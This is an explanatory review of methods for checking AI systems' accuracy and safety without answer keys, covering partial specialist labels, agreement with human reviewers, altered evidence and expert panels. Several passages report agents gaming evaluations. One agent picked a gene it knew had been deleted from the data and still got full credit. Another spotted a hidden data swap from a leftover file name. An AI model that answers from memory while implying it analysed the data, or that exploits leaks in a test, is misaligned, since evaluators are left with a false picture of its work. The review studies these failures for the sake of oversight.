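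Chen and colleagues leave the larger objection open. They say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the fixes persist after further training on other tasks. The study is good evidence that agents can reduce failures that people already know how to measure. Deciding whether those failures are the ones that matter still requires the kind of judgement that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

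The August study included a model much closer to production than the small open ones. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after its full training, closed 72 per cent. This result is more encouraging than the half-point gain on Sonnet 4, but this time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself. Measuring how much safer the model became in other respects would require a test that played no part in the search, like the hidden benchmarks the researchers used for the small models.

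## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Chen and colleagues could rely on benchmarks because people had already worked out how to score each failure. For new kinds of work, the easiest substitute is to have another model do the marking, but its marks can be badly wrong. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested two small open models as judges of answers about perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, the judges accepted 46 and 58 per cent of the wrong answers and reported more than twice the true accuracy.

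Debate is one way to help a judge who has no answer key. Other researchers have tried asking people only which answers are wrong, comparing the system with human reviewers, and changing the evidence to see whether the system's answer changes.

### Ruling out one answer

A difficult medical case can span several specialties, so that no single doctor can name the disease. A cardiologist may still be able to rule out a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from many such partial judgements.

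Each question has *K* options, and each option falls within one specialist's field. Evaluators pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. If the specialist says yes, they have the answer, and if not, they can rule out that option and check whether the system chose it.

A system that answered correctly can't have chosen the ruled-out option. A system that answered wrongly chose one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and because the evaluators picked the specialist at random, the chance that it chose the ruled-out one is 1/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the system's accuracy and *m* is the share of its answers that match the ruled-out option, then

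$$m = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = 1 - (K-1)\,m.$$

With four options and 10 per cent matches, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70 per cent. The evaluators can calculate this without knowing the correct answer to any question. They know that the matching 10 per cent of answers are wrong, but they can't identify the other 20 per cent that are wrong.

The estimate is also imprecise, because multiplying *m* by *K* − 1 multiplies its chance error by the same factor. In this example, evaluators would need about 3.9 times as many ruled-out options as full answers for the same precision. With 16 options and a system that is right 20 per cent of the time, they would need 71 times as many.

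Yin and colleagues tried the method on small OpenAI models. The estimates below average three runs, each with 300 ruled-out options (120 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions):

| Questions | Options | Accuracy from the full answer key | Estimate from ruled-out options | Standard error of one run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 77.0% | 8.0 |
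| MedQA (medicine) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 2.7 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 59.2% | 9.4 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 7.7 |
| Mathematics, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 80.4% | 5.0 |

The averages are close, but the estimate from a single run could easily be off by several points. Estimates that combined ruled-out options with some full answers varied less.

However, no specialists took part. The researchers used the answer key to generate the ruled-out options, so every one was wrong and drawn evenly from the wrong options. The experiments confirm the algebra but can't show whether real specialists would supply labels this good.

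The researchers also used ruled-out options to guide an automated search for better AI workflows. The workflows it found beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. The researchers tried maximising the raw share of non-matches and the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever did better. On GPQA, one search method reached 47.2 per cent with the raw score and 42.4 per cent with the corrected one. The two scores always rank workflows in the same order, so the difference must come from how the search used the numbers, or from chance.

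### Mistaken or selective specialists

Suppose a share ε of the ruled-out options are actually correct, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the system's own. The system then matches a wrongly ruled-out option whenever it is right, and the share of matches becomes

$$m = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1-A}{K-1} + \varepsilon A.$$

Small labelling errors can greatly distort estimated accuracy when there are many options. In *CLImage* (2023), crowd workers were asked to choose a label that did not fit a picture. On a set of pictures with ten possible labels, they chose the true label by mistake 3.93 per cent of the time, according to *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026). At that error rate, a system that is 90 per cent accurate on ten-option questions would appear to be 59 per cent accurate.

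Selective labelling can bias the estimate in either direction. For a system that is right 70 per cent of the time on four-option questions:

| Ruled-out options | Matches | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly drawn and always wrong | 10% | 70% |
| Evenly drawn, but 4% are actually correct | 12.4% | 63% |
| The least tempting wrong option, which accounts for a tenth of the system's errors | 3% | 91% |
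| The most tempting wrong option, which accounts for 60% of its errors | 18% | 46% |

People who can choose which label to rule out seem to prefer obviously wrong ones. The crowd workers tended to rule out labels from a different category, such as a vehicle for a picture of an animal. A system that confuses cats with dogs would rarely label either one "airplane", so checking its answers against these ruled-out labels would overestimate its accuracy.

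Yin and colleagues' procedure avoids this by choosing the option at random, but the specialist must answer every time. If cardiologists could decline the hard cases, they would mostly rule out obviously wrong options, and the estimate would be too high. It would also be too high if specialists accepted the same tempting but wrong answers as the system.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Governments often have two people score each bid for a public contract, and there is no correct score to check theirs against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two reviewers. The paper uses the pilot to illustrate a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The claim for the pilot is that a person and an AI do at least as well as two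 people.

On 200 synthetic tenders, the average inconsistency was 3.0 per cent between two people and 2.8 per cent between a person and the AI. The researchers had also set a limit of 5 per cent, but they apply it in two ways. Their general method applies it to the difference between the new arrangement and the old one, which here is −0.2 points. In the tender case, they apply it to the total inconsistency of 2.8 per cent. The AI passes either way, but an inconsistency of 7 per cent would pass only under the general method, because it is 4 points above the human figure but more than 5 per cent in total.

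Lee and colleagues report with 95 per cent confidence that the total is under the limit. But if each tender counts once, 2.8 per cent of 200 is fewer than six tenders, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 1 to 6 per cent, which would make the result borderline.

A bigger problem is that reviewers can agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer passes or fails each of 200 tenders, and that we somehow know the right verdicts:

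| Pair of reviewers | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy of each | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 194 | 6 | 0 | 98.5% | 3% |
| Often wrong, usually together | 157 | 6 | 37 | 80% | 3% |
| Often wrong, independently | 128 | 64 | 8 | 80% | 32% |

An evaluator who knows only that a pair disagrees on 3 per cent of tenders can't tell whether the pair is excellent or wrong on one tender in five. Both members might make the same errors because they overrate polished writing, for example.

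Lee and colleagues sensibly chose not to train the AI on past tenders, which would have taught it to copy earlier reviewers. But the AI still used the same scoring rules as the human reviewers, so any flaw in those rules would affect both. Adding more AI judges might not help much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 AI judges made such similar errors on three language tasks that, by one measure, they were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

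The tender results support the claim that the new process is about as consistent as the old one. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that agencies can safely adopt it goes beyond this evidence. Disagreement between reviewers prompts someone to look again, so a second reviewer who agrees more often could be a worse safeguard. Since the tenders were synthetic, the researchers could have planted known faults in some and counted how many each pair of reviewers caught.

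### Changing the evidence

An AI system can also reach a correct answer without doing the analysis. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked AI agents which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in data from human hamstring tendon. The correct answer was PECAM1, but the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. One agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

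In that case the agent admitted what it had done. Zhang and Li prove that, in general, an evaluator cannot tell whether an answer rests on the evidence by examining a single run, however closely. For any run, two agents could produce the same full record, including the code, the outputs and the answer, even though only one of them would have changed its conclusion if the data had pointed to a different answer. An evaluator who has only the record must give both agents the same score.

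The proof does not cover evaluators who can inspect the model's internals. The same reasoning limits the remedy, because two agents could respond identically to every change the evaluators try but differently to one they don't try.

Zhang and Li made several versions of the data for 18 questions in cell biology. One version only shuffled and renamed entries, which should not change the answer. Another removed the evidence for the correct answer, and another reversed it, for example by swapping the values of two genes. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm what each version supported. They also had to disguise their edits, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file.

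| Claude agents | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original data | 95% |
| Accuracy with no data at all | 83% |
| Benchmark credit after the evidence was removed | 77% |
| Runs that followed reversed evidence | 61% |
| Correct, and responded properly to both changes | 41% |

In the last row, either a changed answer or a warning counts as a proper response to missing evidence. If only a warning counts, every agent tested falls to between 17 and 28 per cent.

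Keeping the original answer isn't always a fault, since a biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established knowledge. But most runs that kept it never mentioned a conflict. The multiple-choice format partly caused the results with missing evidence. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the credit after evidence was removed fell from 77 to 31 per cent.

Prior knowledge seems to explain much of the rest. When the researchers replaced gene names with meaningless codes on ten questions, accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. This is encouraging for research on new questions, where an agent has no answer to remember, although it may still have a mistaken expectation.

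An agent can also follow the evidence and be wrong. In a synthetic genetics problem, one agent estimated the difference between two groups as 1.87, when the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the groups, it answered −1.87. Evaluators could run this check without knowing the true value, because swapping the groups must reverse the sign of the difference. The check would show that the agent had used the data, but not that its estimate was too small.

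For many questions, nobody knows how the answer should change. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 cell-biology questions could be decided from the data with a single statistic. Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer.

### What each method can detect

| Method | Main assumption | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled-out options | Specialists are right, and the options are evenly drawn | Low overall accuracy | Which of the remaining answers are wrong |
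| Agreement | The human reviewers are good enough, and the AI doesn't share their errors | An AI that departs from human practice | Mistakes that people and the AI both make |
| Changed evidence | Evaluators know how the answer should change | Answers that do not depend on the data | Faulty analysis that responds to the data |

Of these methods, only the one based on ruled-out options estimates accuracy. For an AI reviewer of research, changing the evidence is probably the most useful addition to ordinary scoring, because evaluators can insert a known flaw into a study even when they don't know whether its conclusion is true.

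### When experts disagree

Each method relies on people with sound judgement, but well-qualified people may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists separately rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, using a shared scoring guide. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

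Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists followed different clinical philosophies, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural context. If they rate a response 5, 5 and 1, the average of 3.7 matches none of their ratings and hides that one of them may consider the response dangerous. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more precise but wouldn't settle who is right. Three people can't show how common each view is, but they can reveal a dispute that a single expert would not, which is a good reason to use a panel whose members judge independently before they confer.

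In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, Forum AI, builds AI judges from such panels. Senior experts explain how they assess real AI responses, and staff turn the explanations into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards independently, and a senior expert settles any differences. For AI reporting of news, two experts agreed well about what type of source a response cited (0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed less about whether a response was politically neutral (0.72) or which way it leaned (0.65).

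An AI judge built on the expert panel's standards identified bad sources much better than judges that used rules written by AI agents. But the panel's verdicts were also the measure of success, so the comparison shows that the judge had learned the panel's standards, not that those standards were right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't objective truth and that another equally qualified panel might decide differently.

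Even factual claims can divide experts. *NewsBench* (2026) gives the example of a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts may disagree about whether the evidence supports "most", and the benchmark has senior experts choose the official label. Forum AI refers its deepest disagreements to a larger group and, if necessary, a majority vote. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to mark ambiguous cases as ambiguous. A hospital choosing a mental-health chatbot would learn more from those labels than from a single verdict, because it could see which responses divided the experts and decide whose approach to follow.
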